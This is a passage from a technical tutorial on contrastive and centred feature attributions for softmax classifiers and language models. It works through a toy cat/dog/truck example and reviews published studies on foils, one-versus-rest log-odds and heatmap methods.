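A zero for "dog" can mean that the model ignores the feature, that it uses the feature equally for all classes, that the feature is average for "dog" but not for other classes, or that positive and negative effects cancel. Adding two features to the toy model lets us compare these cases. A date stamp has a weight of 0 for every class. Grass raises the "dog" logit by 1 in photographs without fur, lowers it by 1 in photographs with fur, and doesn't affect the other logits.

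The photograph in the table has all five features, and the baseline has none. The logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 5, 3 and 0, and "dog" has a probability of 0.118. The contributions are Shapley values for the three classes, in the same order.

| Feature | Raw | Centred | Effect of removing it from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date stamp | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing changes |
| Sharp focus | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Every logit falls by 1, and the probabilities stay the same |
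| Pointed ears | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | The probability of "dog" rises to 0.259 |
| Grass | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The probability of "dog" rises to 0.268 |

Checking the scores for every class is enough to identify the pointed ears, because their scores for "cat" and "truck" are not zero. Their score of zero for "dog" means only that they raise the "dog" logit by as much as they raise the average logit. Their effect on the probability of "dog" still depends on the photograph.

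Sharp focus and the date stamp affect the raw logits differently. Because of shift invariance, however, this difference exists only in the model's internal calculation and can't be detected from its predictions.

Grass has the same scores as the date stamp in both columns because its effects cancel out. Half of the feature orders add grass before fur, which raises the "dog" logit by 1, and half add it afterward, which lowers the logit by 1. Removing grass from the photograph reveals its effect. Averaging a feature's effects over many photographs can also hide them. If half of the photographs show fur, removing grass changes the "dog" logit by zero on average, even though it changes the logit in every photograph with grass.

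#### Zeros that come from the method

The attribution method can also cause cancellation. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers by computing $i_1 - \max(0,\, i_1 - i_2)$. With inputs of 2 and 1 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. Rescale, DeepLIFT's simpler rule for nonlinear functions, gives $i_1$ a contribution of +2 through the first term and −2 through the second, for a total of 0, while $i_2$ gets the full 1. But setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero, so both matter.

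A second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative changes that reach a neuron and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added. In this example, $i_1$ contributes −1.5 instead of −2 through the second term, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. One output of their network indicated whether a sequence contained both the GATA1 and TAL1 patterns, so the evidence from one pattern depended on the other. In sequences with both, the Rescale rule, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input occasionally gave strong matches to TAL1 a total score of zero or less for this output, but RevealCancel never did. The researchers had planted the patterns themselves, so they knew these low scores were wrong.

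RevealCancel can make the opposite mistake, assigning a nonzero score where zero is right. This may happen when a neuron responds only above some threshold and the input below it is noise. In the DNA test, using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers gave less noisy scores.

### ContrastiveCAMs

Heatmaps for image networks can contain a part shared by all classes in every region of the image. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, remove this part with a method called ContrastiveCAMs, which starts from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of a network divides the image into a grid of cells, often 7 by 7. To compute the map $A_k$ for class $k$, HiResCAM multiplies each activation in a cell by the gradient of the class's logit with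 respect to that activation, then adds up the products within the cell. If the layer that computes the logits is linear and has no intercepts, the cells of $A_k$ add up to the logit of class $k$, which is not true of Grad-CAM.

Setpal and Liu prove that adding the same map $M$ to every class's heatmap leaves the probabilities unchanged. This changes every logit by the total of $M$, and the softmax cancels the shared change. Because $M$ can have a different value in every cell, rather than a single shift per image, it can make any region look important or unimportant for every class.

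Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's:

$$C_{k,k'} = A_k - A_{k'}$$

Averaging these maps over all $K$ choices of $k'$ gives $A_k$ minus the mean map, which is DeepLIFT's adjustment applied to each cell. Piland and colleagues also subtract the other classes' mean in one version of DiffGradCAM, but their maps, like Grad-CAM's, are less closely connected to the logits.

Setpal and Liu call the contrastive maps unique because these maps don't change when the same $M$ is added to all the original maps. The proof covers only additions that all classes share. Raising one cell of the "dog" map by 1 and lowering another by 1 would leave every logit the same but change the contrastive maps for "dog". The probabilities determine the total of each contrastive map, but not how that total is spread over the image.

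#### When zero means no influence

The contrastive maps for one class are enough to calculate its probability:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} \exp\bigl(-\sum_{\text{cells}} C_{k,k'}\bigr)}$$

In the toy model, where features take the place of cells, the total for "dog" is −1 against "cat", 0 against itself and 4 against "truck". The formula gives $1/(e^{1} + e^{0} + e^{-4})$, or 0.268.

A cell does not influence the prediction if its value is zero in a class's maps against every rival. The cell's raw scores are then equal for all classes, so its maps for every other pair of classes are zero too. Sharp focus meets this condition, but pointed ears do not, because they count −1 for "dog" against "cat" and +1 against "truck". These values cancel in the averaged map for "dog", so a zero in one averaged map doesn't establish that a cell has no influence. Checking that the cell is zero in the averaged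 maps of all the classes is equivalent to checking one class's maps against every rival.

"No influence" here means that the cell's term in the sum is zero for this image. Changing the image at that spot could still have an effect. For example, painting wheels onto an empty patch of background could give the cell a large score. A cell in the last layer also responds to parts of the image outside its own square.

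#### Training with contrastive maps

Setpal and Liu use the condition to train networks that rely less on the background, or context. A mask marks each cell as object or context. Write $t$ for the correct class. Their loss for one image is

$$\ln \sum_{k} \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{\text{object}} C_{t,k} + \sum_{\text{context}} |C_{t,k}|\Bigr)$$

The usual cross-entropy loss would have $-C_{t,k}$ in both sums, so it rewards context that favours the correct class. The new loss penalises context that favours any class over another, including the correct one, but not context that adds the same amount to every class.

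A penalty on raw heatmaps lacks this property. A network can satisfy it by subtracting the same map from every class, which moves the heatmaps off the background without changing any prediction. Setpal and Liu show images where this seems to have happened in a network trained with GALS, an older method that steers heatmaps toward the object. The raw heatmaps focus on the object, but the contrastive maps show that the prediction was based on the context.

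They tested their loss on four image collections by fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks. In Waterbirds-100, every training photograph shows a waterbird by water or a landbird on land, and the shifted test set swaps the backgrounds. ImageNet-BG replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, and Spawrious puts four breeds of dog in unfamiliar settings. Hard-ImageNet has 15 classes whose context is unusually informative. The table gives percentages for networks with 14-by-14 heatmaps, averaged over three runs, with ordinary training first and the new loss second. Context share is the percentage of the correct class's averaged contrastive map, in absolute values, that lies outside the object.

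| Images | Context share | Accuracy, usual context | Accuracy, changed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100 | 58.8 → 9.5 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 38.4 → 79.1 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-BG | 28.3 → 9.3 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 76.8 |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 47.3 → 11.0 | – | 79.8 → 88.7 |
| Hard-ImageNet | 66.5 → 31.1 | 95.8 → 88.5 | – |

The loss reduced the context share everywhere and improved accuracy in changed contexts, but lowered it somewhat in familiar ones. On Hard-ImageNet, Setpal and Liu also covered the object with a grey mask. The ordinary network still classified 81.2% of the images correctly, compared with 37.1% after training with the new loss. This test gives stronger evidence than the context share because it changes the image. The context share is calculated from the averaged map, so it misses context that is average for the correct class but favours some rivals over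 others.

These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from removing the shared part. Waterbirds-100 has only two classes, so a network needs just one logit and its raw heatmap is already a contrast. The new loss still reached 79.1% there, compared with 63.2% for GALS, and that gap must come from the different form of the loss. Setpal and Liu suggest that older guidance methods do poorly on harder tasks because they use raw heatmaps. But one such method, which penalises only positive scores in the context, raised the context share on Waterbirds-100 from 46.1% to 56.0% in networks with 7-by-7 heatmaps. A shared part can't have caused that increase. The paper does not report a direct test, which would apply the new loss to raw heatmaps on a task with many classes.

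On Waterbirds-100, the advantage over the best competing method was also small compared with the variation between runs. Ordinary training with the birds pasted onto other backgrounds worked better, reaching 92.7% accuracy on the shifted images. However, the same technique reduced accuracy on the hardest version of Spawrious to 32.2%.

The method needs object masks during training, but rough ones can be enough. When Setpal and Liu distorted the masks until they overlapped the originals by about half, accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds-100 images was still 76.1%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, most of the gain disappeared. The method does not extend naturally to vision transformers, whose attention layers mix information from different parts of the image.

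### When a shared feature matters

If a network needs a sharp picture to recognise anything, sharp focus doesn't add the same amount to every logit, so the rule of reporting zero doesn't fully apply. Suppose a different model can detect fur and pointed ears only in sharp photographs, and sharp focus has no other effect. For a photograph with all three features, the Shapley values of sharp focus are 2 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −0.5 for "truck". Centring subtracts the mean of 1 and leaves 1, 0.5 and −1.5, so the feature's role is still visible. The zero rule applies fully only when a feature raises all the logits equally, whatever else is in the photograph.

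Even then, the feature can matter to a system that uses the logits for something besides choosing a class. A classifier might reject an input when its largest logit is too small, on the assumption that the input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the toy model rejects photographs with a largest logit below 4.5. A sharp photograph with fur and pointed ears has a largest logit of 5, and a blurred one has 4. The system classifies the sharp photograph as a cat and rejects the blurred one, although their softmax probabilities are identical. A score of zero for sharp focus would be misleading in an explanation of the rejection.

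But why the system answered at all and why it chose "cat" are separate questions about different outputs. The rejection test uses the largest logit, for which sharp focus has an attribution of +1, although its attribution for the choice between classes is zero. A report can cover both by listing each feature's mean contribution beside its centred contributions, since the two add up to the raw values.

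The mean contribution is also useful for inspecting a network's internals. Lerma and Lucas altered a network by adding a hidden term to every logit. The altered network would look normal in any explanation based on centred logits, so an auditor would need the raw logits to find the term. Someone designing a rejection test also has reason for caution, because the test relies on the common part of the logits, which the basic training loss does not control.

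### Features shared by some classes

Fur supports "cat" and "dog" equally and counts against "truck". Centring keeps these signs but makes the evidence against "truck" the largest entry in magnitude. The exclamation mark in Jurafsky and Martin's review classifier follows a similar pattern, with centred weights of about 3.07 for positive, 2.67 for negative and −5.73 for neutral.

The number of classes that share a feature determines how much of its contribution survives. If a feature adds $c$ to the logits of $m$ out of $K$ classes and nothing to the rest, its centred contributions are

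$$c\Bigl(1 - \frac{m}{K}\Bigr) \text{ for the classes that share it, and } -\frac{cm}{K} \text{ for the others.}$$

With 1,000 classes, a feature that adds 2 to the logits of 100 animal classes gets a score of +1.8 for each of them and −0.2 for each of the other 900. If it adds 2 to the logits of 999 classes, it gets only +0.002 for each of them and almost −2 for the remaining class. Its scores then make it evidence against a single class, which matches its effect on the probabilities.

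Centring does not show whether a partly shared feature helps to separate the classes that are still plausible. Fur and pointed ears both have a centred contribution of +1 to "cat". Adding fur to a photograph with sharp focus and pointed ears raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.727, while adding pointed ears to one with sharp focus and fur raises it from 0.488 to 0.727. Fur has less effect because its contribution to "cat" relative to "dog" is exactly zero, so it reduces only the probability of "truck", which was just 0.090 before fur was added.

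## Explaining one class against one other class

When the toy model labels a photograph "cat", a user may already know that the photograph shows no truck and want to know only why the model labeled it "cat" rather than "dog". The alternative class, here "dog", is called the foil. For a softmax classifier, a simple way to answer this question is to take the difference between the two logits and divide it among the features.

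### Why this rather than that?

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people usually explain it by the spark alone. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton approaches such choices through questions about why one thing happened rather than another, called the foil. For example, a drought may explain why a famine came to India this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries.

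Lipton's difference condition, set out in the 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation*, requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science research on explanation, credits Hesslow with an earlier definition of the same kind.

Causes common to both sides therefore don't explain the difference. Lipton's example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice unless Oxford invited him too. His wish to be near good friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends at both.

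Lipton argues that we can't answer "why P rather than Q?" by explaining why P happened and adding that P ruled out Q, because the answer would be the same for every foil Q. An explanation of a single logit has this defect. For example, if fur has an attribution of +2 for "cat", that value is the same whether the rival class is "dog", which fur supports equally, or "truck", which fur counts against.

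A classifier needs a graded version of Lipton's condition, because pointed ears support both "cat" and "dog" but support "cat" more. Lipton also leaves open what to do when some differences favor one class and others favor the other. Additive attributions handle this by summing the positive and negative contributions.

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposes a further limit, that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why E is true rather than A only if it makes E more probable than A. By this standard, the toy model can't be used to explain why a photograph with sharp focus, fur and pointed ears shows a dog rather than a cat. The attributions for "dog" over "cat" can still be calculated, but they add up to −1, so they explain why the model favors "cat".

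### Subtracting one explanation from another

The log-odds of class $a$ against class $b$ are the difference between their logits. If an attribution method is linear in the output, the attribution for $a$ over $b$ is therefore

$$\phi_i^{a:b} = \phi_i(z_a - z_b) = \phi_i^a - \phi_i^b$$

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are all linear in this sense, so subtracting class $b$'s attributions from class $a$'s explains $a$ against $b$. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the differences add up to the change in $\ln(p_a/p_b)$ between the baseline and the input. A shift common to all logits cancels in the subtraction, so raw and centred contributions give the same result.

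For the photograph with all three features and a baseline with none, the pairwise attributions are as follows:

| Feature | Cat over dog | Dog over truck | Cat over truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp focus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Pointed ears | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | +1 | +4 | +5 |

Pointed ears multiply the odds of "cat" against "dog" by $e^1$, or about 2.7, and fur multiplies the odds of "dog" against "truck" by $e^3$, or about 20. Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of every attribution. The column for "cat" over "truck" is the sum of the other two. With $K$ classes, the $K-1$ comparisons against one fixed class determine all the others.

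The log-odds between two classes do not depend on the logits of other classes. Adding wheels to the photograph raises only the "truck" logit, so the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" stay at 1, but the gap between their probabilities shrinks from 0.46 to 0.36. Subtracting attributions for probabilities instead of logits will therefore make wheels appear to affect the choice between "cat" and "dog".

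A pairwise attribution needs both a class to compare with (the foil) and an input to compare with (the baseline). For example, if half of the images in the reference population have pointed ears, the ears in this photograph get +0.5 for "cat" over "dog" instead of +1.

The subtraction must also come before any nonlinear step. For two of the methods it tests, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) divides each class's attribution vector by its Euclidean length before subtracting. In the toy model, the attributions for sharp focus, fur and pointed ears are (1, 2, 2) for "cat" and (1, 2, 1) for "dog", with lengths of 3 and about 2.45. Dividing first gives −0.07, −0.15 and +0.26 for "cat" over "dog". Sharp focus and fur now seem to favour "dog", although the model uses them identically for both classes.

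### Projecting onto the difference between two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast inside the network. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit as $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the input and $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$. For a predicted class (the "fact") and a foil, let $u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$. The logit difference is then $u \cdot h$, so only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ affects the choice between the two classes. Jacovi and colleagues keep this part and discard the rest:

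$$C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

In the toy model, the three features can serve as the representation, so $h = (1, 1, 1)$ for the full photograph. For "cat" over "dog", $u$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, and the projection keeps only the pointed ears. For "dog" over "truck", $u$ is $(0, 3, 1)$, and the projection is $(0, 1.2, 0.4)$.

To measure how much a feature matters, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and compare the model's probabilities before ($p$) and after ($q$), counting only the two classes:

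$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}$$

Masking words gives a positive $\delta$ if the words favoured the fact and a negative $\delta$ if they favoured the foil. Each fraction in $\delta$ is the sigmoid of a logit difference, which the projection preserves, so $\delta$ is the same with or without the projection.

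Jacovi and colleagues studied a language model trained to predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. Such models often predict entailment when all the important words of the second sentence also occur in the first. The researchers erased information about this overlap from the model's internal representation. For predictions of entailment, $\delta$ was 0.433 against "neutral" but only 0.006 against "contradiction". The model used overlap mainly to rule out "neutral", which an explanation of "entailment" alone would not have revealed.

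Another model classified short biographies into 27 professions. Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns to see which distinctions between professions depended on them. When the model predicted "paralegal", the average $\delta$ was 10.5% against "attorney", 1.2% against "accountant" and 0.02% against "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. When the model predicted "physician", the average against "nurse" was −0.3%, so names and pronouns slightly favoured "nurse" and the prediction rested on other evidence.

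A feature with a small $\delta$ may still be relevant to a foil, because $\delta$ is a difference between probabilities and so suffers from saturation. Removing the pointed ears from the toy photograph gives a $\delta$ of 0.23 for "cat" against "dog" and 0.04 for "cat" against "truck". The ears contribute twice as much to the log-odds against "truck" as against "dog", but "truck" was improbable with or without them. The tiny value for "composer" may likewise reflect how unlikely that profession already was.

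### Contrast in next-word prediction

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought the idea to language models, where each of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens is a class. Their opening example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation highlights "from", because a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow it, but that doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to other such verbs. An explanation of why it preferred "barking" to "crying" highlights "dog", and an explanation of why it preferred "barking" to "walking" highlights "stop".

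Yin and Neubig adapted three methods by replacing the target's score with the difference between the target's and the foil's:

- Gradient norm adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient for each input token, so it has no sign.
- Gradient times input gives each token a signed score.
- Erasure blanks out one token at a time and records the change in the difference.

#### Agreement with grammar

They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which earlier word should settle the choice, in this case "Katherine". They ranked all the earlier tokens by score and noted that word's position. The measure is the mean of 1 divided by the position, so it equals 1 if the right word always ranks first. The table shows results for three of the eleven sets of sentences, followed by the averages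 over all eleven for GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo, a somewhat larger model.

| Sentences | Random scores | Gradient × input | With foil | Erasure | With foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun, GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Verb separated from its subject, GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Noun directly after "this" or "that", GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
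| Average, GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average, GPT-Neo | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Adding a foil helped on average, but not in every case. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input did no better than random scores. Contrast also did worse in the third row, where the relevant word comes immediately before the prediction. Ordinary gradient times input tends to favour the preceding token, so it may have found the right word there only because of its position. Yin and Neubig report that the advantage of contrast generally grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction.

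In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) calculate how much each input token contributes to a logit through the network's layers, then subtract its contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the target's. Their scores matched the grammatical evidence better than those from contrastive gradient and erasure methods. They left out two of the sentence sets because a model could often infer that a subject is plural from "many" or "most" as well as from the noun. Such tests have this weakness in general, because grammar shows which word a model should rely on, but the model may rely on another.

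#### Predicting the model's choices

Yin and Neubig also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses in total. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases, so always picking the correct word would have done no better than chance.

| Explanation shown | All guesses correct | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
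|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input with foil | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure with foil | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.05). It had a much larger effect on whether they found an erasure-based explanation useful. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance with any of the explanations.

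#### Changing the prediction

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested contrastive attributions by masking the highest-scored words of a text and having a second language model fill the gaps so as to switch the prediction to the foil. They used the label with the second-highest logit as the foil. If the scores are good, masking a few words should be enough. They increased the masked share in steps of 10%, up to 50%.

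On film reviews with two labels, one such test needed to mask an average of 33.5% of the tokens with gradient norms, 35.5% with erasure and 44.6% with random scores. Integrated Gradients (45.7%) and KernelSHAP (44.1%), which estimates Shapley values, were close to random. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the attributions of only these two methods before subtracting, which may have contributed, although they also calculated Integrated Gradients with only five steps. On news articles with four labels, naming a foil did not make the attributions informative: the methods needed 42.0% to 44.0% of the tokens masked, and random scores needed 44.0%.

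### Failures on realistic benchmarks

These experiments used short texts or foils that were easy to choose. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied 926 failures of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks with software tools. They wanted to know why a model had preferred a wrong token to a better one, so they first had to find both tokens:

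1. Four other language models each proposed the token where the answer first went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two of them agreed.
2. As the foil, Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked token among the model's top ten that would lead to a correct continuation. If there was none, they searched the top ten of a larger model or chose a token by hand.
3. They kept the pair only if substituting the foil actually put the answer back on track, and if the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1.

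About 21% of the failures passed the selection criteria, from 17.0% on the tool-use benchmark to 40.7% in mathematics. The main reason for exclusion was that no token qualified as a foil, which ruled out about two thirds of all failures on the instruction and tool-use benchmarks. The results therefore cover mistakes that changing one token can repair, not those that build up gradually over an answer.

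Tan and colleagues then used a version of LRP to divide the logit difference among the earlier tokens. A positive score means that an earlier token supports the wrong token over the foil, and a negative score means the reverse. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative. In the larger Qwen3-4B, its score was clearly negative.

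In an analysis of 57 failures from three of the benchmarks, the scores of the earlier tokens showed a likely reason in 34 cases. Tracing the scores through the network's layers explained some of the other 23, but many failures in mathematics stayed unexplained. For instance, Qwen3-0.6B had correctly written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, but then continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. Scores for earlier tokens can't show where the arithmetic went wrong.

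It also takes judgement to decide whether a heatmap reveals a reason. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of the programming cases. Their most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, which depends on how much weight they thought the word deserved.

A further test did not depend on such judgements. In all 60 failures tested, masking the highest-scored tokens removed the wrong token from first place, after an average of 1.7 masked tokens. When plain gradients were used to choose the tokens, the average was 3.7, and masking failed in a few cases. This supports the positive scores, but the test did not include randomly chosen tokens for comparison or check whether the foil took first place.

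### "Yes" against "no"

The foil is easiest to choose when a question has only two answers. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five audio language models artificial ten-second recordings and asked questions such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They had assembled the recordings themselves, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred.

They added up the evidence for "yes", including variants such as "Yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two logits:

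$$m = L_{\text{yes}} - L_{\text{no}}$$

They then divided the recording into 20 windows, silenced them in random orders and calculated each window's Shapley value. They explained $m$ if the model had answered "yes" and $-m$ if it had answered "no", so a positive score always means that the window supports the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

When a study groups tokens like this, it can take the logarithm of the summed exponentials of each group's logits. The difference between the two results is the log-odds of one group against the other, which doesn't change if every logit shifts by the same amount. The difference between the groups' mean logits doesn't change either, but the difference between their summed logits stays the same only if both groups have the same number of tokens.

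Morais and colleagues called an answer grounded if the relevant sounds received more attribution per second than the recording as a whole. Between 67% and 73% of the wrong answers were grounded, depending on the model. In 24% to 39% of all cases, the answer was grounded but the attribution mostly supported the wrong answer. An unsigned heatmap would show that the model responded to the right part of the recording, but not that the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

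The threshold for "grounded" is low enough that randomly scattered attributions would often meet it. Each explanation also used only about five random orders, so Morais and colleagues draw conclusions from averages over thousands of questions, not from individual recordings.

### Choosing the foil

With three or more classes, changing the foil can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Pointed ears get −1 for "dog" over "cat" and +1 for "dog" over "truck". Neither score is more correct, but a reader who has the wrong foil in mind will misread the explanation. Jacovi and colleagues note that when an explanation doesn't state a contrast, people often assume one.

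A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 49,999 possible foils for every prediction. One set of attributions per class is enough to calculate the attributions for every pair, but there are too many for anyone to read, so someone has to choose which pairs to examine.

The choice of foil depends on the question. For a wrong prediction, Jacovi and colleagues use the correct label, which shows what made the model choose the wrong class instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the runner-up, which shows what decided between the two highest-scoring classes. But the runner-up can differ between inputs, so averaging these scores over many inputs mixes comparisons against different classes. Another option is to combine all the foils into a single alternative.

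Some foils are nearly interchangeable. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. Yin and Neubig compared frequent target words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. For the target "he", one group contained feminine pronouns such as "she" and "her". For "page", one contained plural nouns such as "tabs" and "icons". One foil from each group might therefore be enough, but Yin and Neubig do not measure how much the explanations vary within a group.

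### Helping the target or harming the foil

A positive pairwise score means that a feature moves the odds toward the target and away from the foil. It doesn't reveal whether the target gains, the foil loses or both move in the same direction. Yin and Neubig describe their contrastive gradient as the influence of a token on raising the target's probability while lowering the foil's, but the score only requires the ratio between them to grow. In the table, adding pointed ears to a photograph has a pairwise score of +1 each time:

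| Already in the photograph | Comparison | Probability of target | Probability of foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Dog over truck | 0.018 → 0.042 | 0.965 → 0.844 |
| Wheels | Cat over dog | 0.018 → 0.114 | 0.018 → 0.042 |
| Sharp focus and fur | Dog over truck | 0.488 → 0.268 | 0.024 → 0.005 |

In the last row, the ears count for "dog" over "truck" even though they nearly halve the probability of "dog". Both classes lose probability to "cat", which the comparison leaves out.

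Splitting the score into its two logit attributions does not solve the problem, because the split depends on the arbitrary shift. With the original ear weights, the ears raise the "dog" logit by 1 and do not change the "truck" logit. With the equivalent weights of 0, −1 and −2, they lower the "dog" logit by 1 and the "truck" logit by 2.

The change in each class's probability is well defined, and one extra run of the model without the feature is enough to find it. These changes matter less when the two classes share nearly all the probability, as "yes" and "no" should when a model answers a yes-or-no question, because one class can then gain very little unless the other loses.

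## Explaining one class against all the others

A pairwise explanation needs a foil, and with many classes there may be no obvious one. Another option is to treat all the other classes as a single foil and explain the one-versus-rest log-odds, which compare the target's probability with the combined probability of the rest. Any change to the input that raises these log-odds also raises the target's probability. The drawback is that the foil is now a mixture of classes whose proportions change with the input.

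### Combining the rivals into one score

For a target class $t$, the softmax denominator cancels from the odds, which leaves

$$m_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \ln\sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s}$$

The last term acts as the logit of a single class that combines all the others. For the photograph with sharp focus, fur and pointed ears, "dog" and "truck" have logits of 4 and 0, which combine to 4.018. The one-versus-rest log-odds of "cat" are therefore 5 − 4.018 = 0.982. Adding the same amount to every logit changes both terms equally, so $m_t$ stays the same.

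The chain rule shows how $m_t$ responds to a small change in the input:

$$\nabla m_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

The gradient is the target class's gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients. The weight $\alpha_s$ of class $s$ is its share of the total probability assigned to those other classes.

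*Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed to speed up training. If $t$ is the correct class, the usual cross-entropy loss equals $\ln(1+e^{-m_t})$. The loss on a training example therefore depends on the logits only through the one-versus-rest log-odds of the correct class, which is one reason to explain these log-odds.

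Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), arrived at the same weights from the side of explanation. Their "weighted contrast" takes any attribution method and subtracts the rivals' attributions from the target's:

$$\phi_i^{t,\text{weighted}} = \phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi_i^s$$

They proved that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the target's probability. The proof is short. The derivative of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ with respect to $p$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

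$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla m_t$$

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$, which comes from the softmax slope formula, is positive and the same for every feature, so the two gradients give each feature the same sign and rank the features in the same order. This factor makes Huaiguang Cai's probability heatmaps fade when the network is nearly certain, and the gradient of $m_t$ lacks it.

The equivalence holds only at a single input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients add up changes over many inputs, and the factor varies from input to input. For a photograph with only wheels and pointed ears, the ears' Shapley value for "dog" is −0.032 for the probability but +0.229 for the one-versus-rest log-odds.

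Wang and Wang extend their result to Integrated Gradients by considering networks without bias terms. In these networks, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same attributions for a logit as gradient times input. The argument does not carry over to probabilities, because doubling the input doubles the logits but not the probabilities. We can check this with the toy model, which has no intercepts. For the full photograph, gradient times input on the log-odds of "cat" attributes 0.054 to fur and 1.018 to pointed ears, a total of 1.07. The log-odds rise by 1.675 from the baseline, and the Integrated Gradients attributions would sum to that full amount.

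### Mean, strongest-rival and weighted contrasts

DiffGradCAM offers two simpler ways to combine the rivals: mean contrast, which weights them equally, and strongest-rival contrast, which Wang and Wang call "max contrast". The table compares both with weighted contrast for the full photograph. Sharp focus has an attribution of zero throughout the table.

| Target and feature | Mean | Strongest rival | Weighted |
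|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, fur | 1.5 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Cat, pointed ears | 1.5 | 1 | 1.018 |
| Dog, fur | 1.5 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Dog, pointed ears | 0 | −1 | −0.987 |
| Truck, fur | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Truck, pointed ears | −1.5 | −2 | −1.731 |

Mean contrast is the centred contribution multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, here 1.5. It gives fur as much credit for "cat" as pointed ears, although the only likely alternative is another furry animal. Strongest-rival contrast is a pairwise explanation with an automatically chosen foil. Weighted contrast gives similar results to strongest-rival contrast here because one rival has most of the remaining probability in each case.

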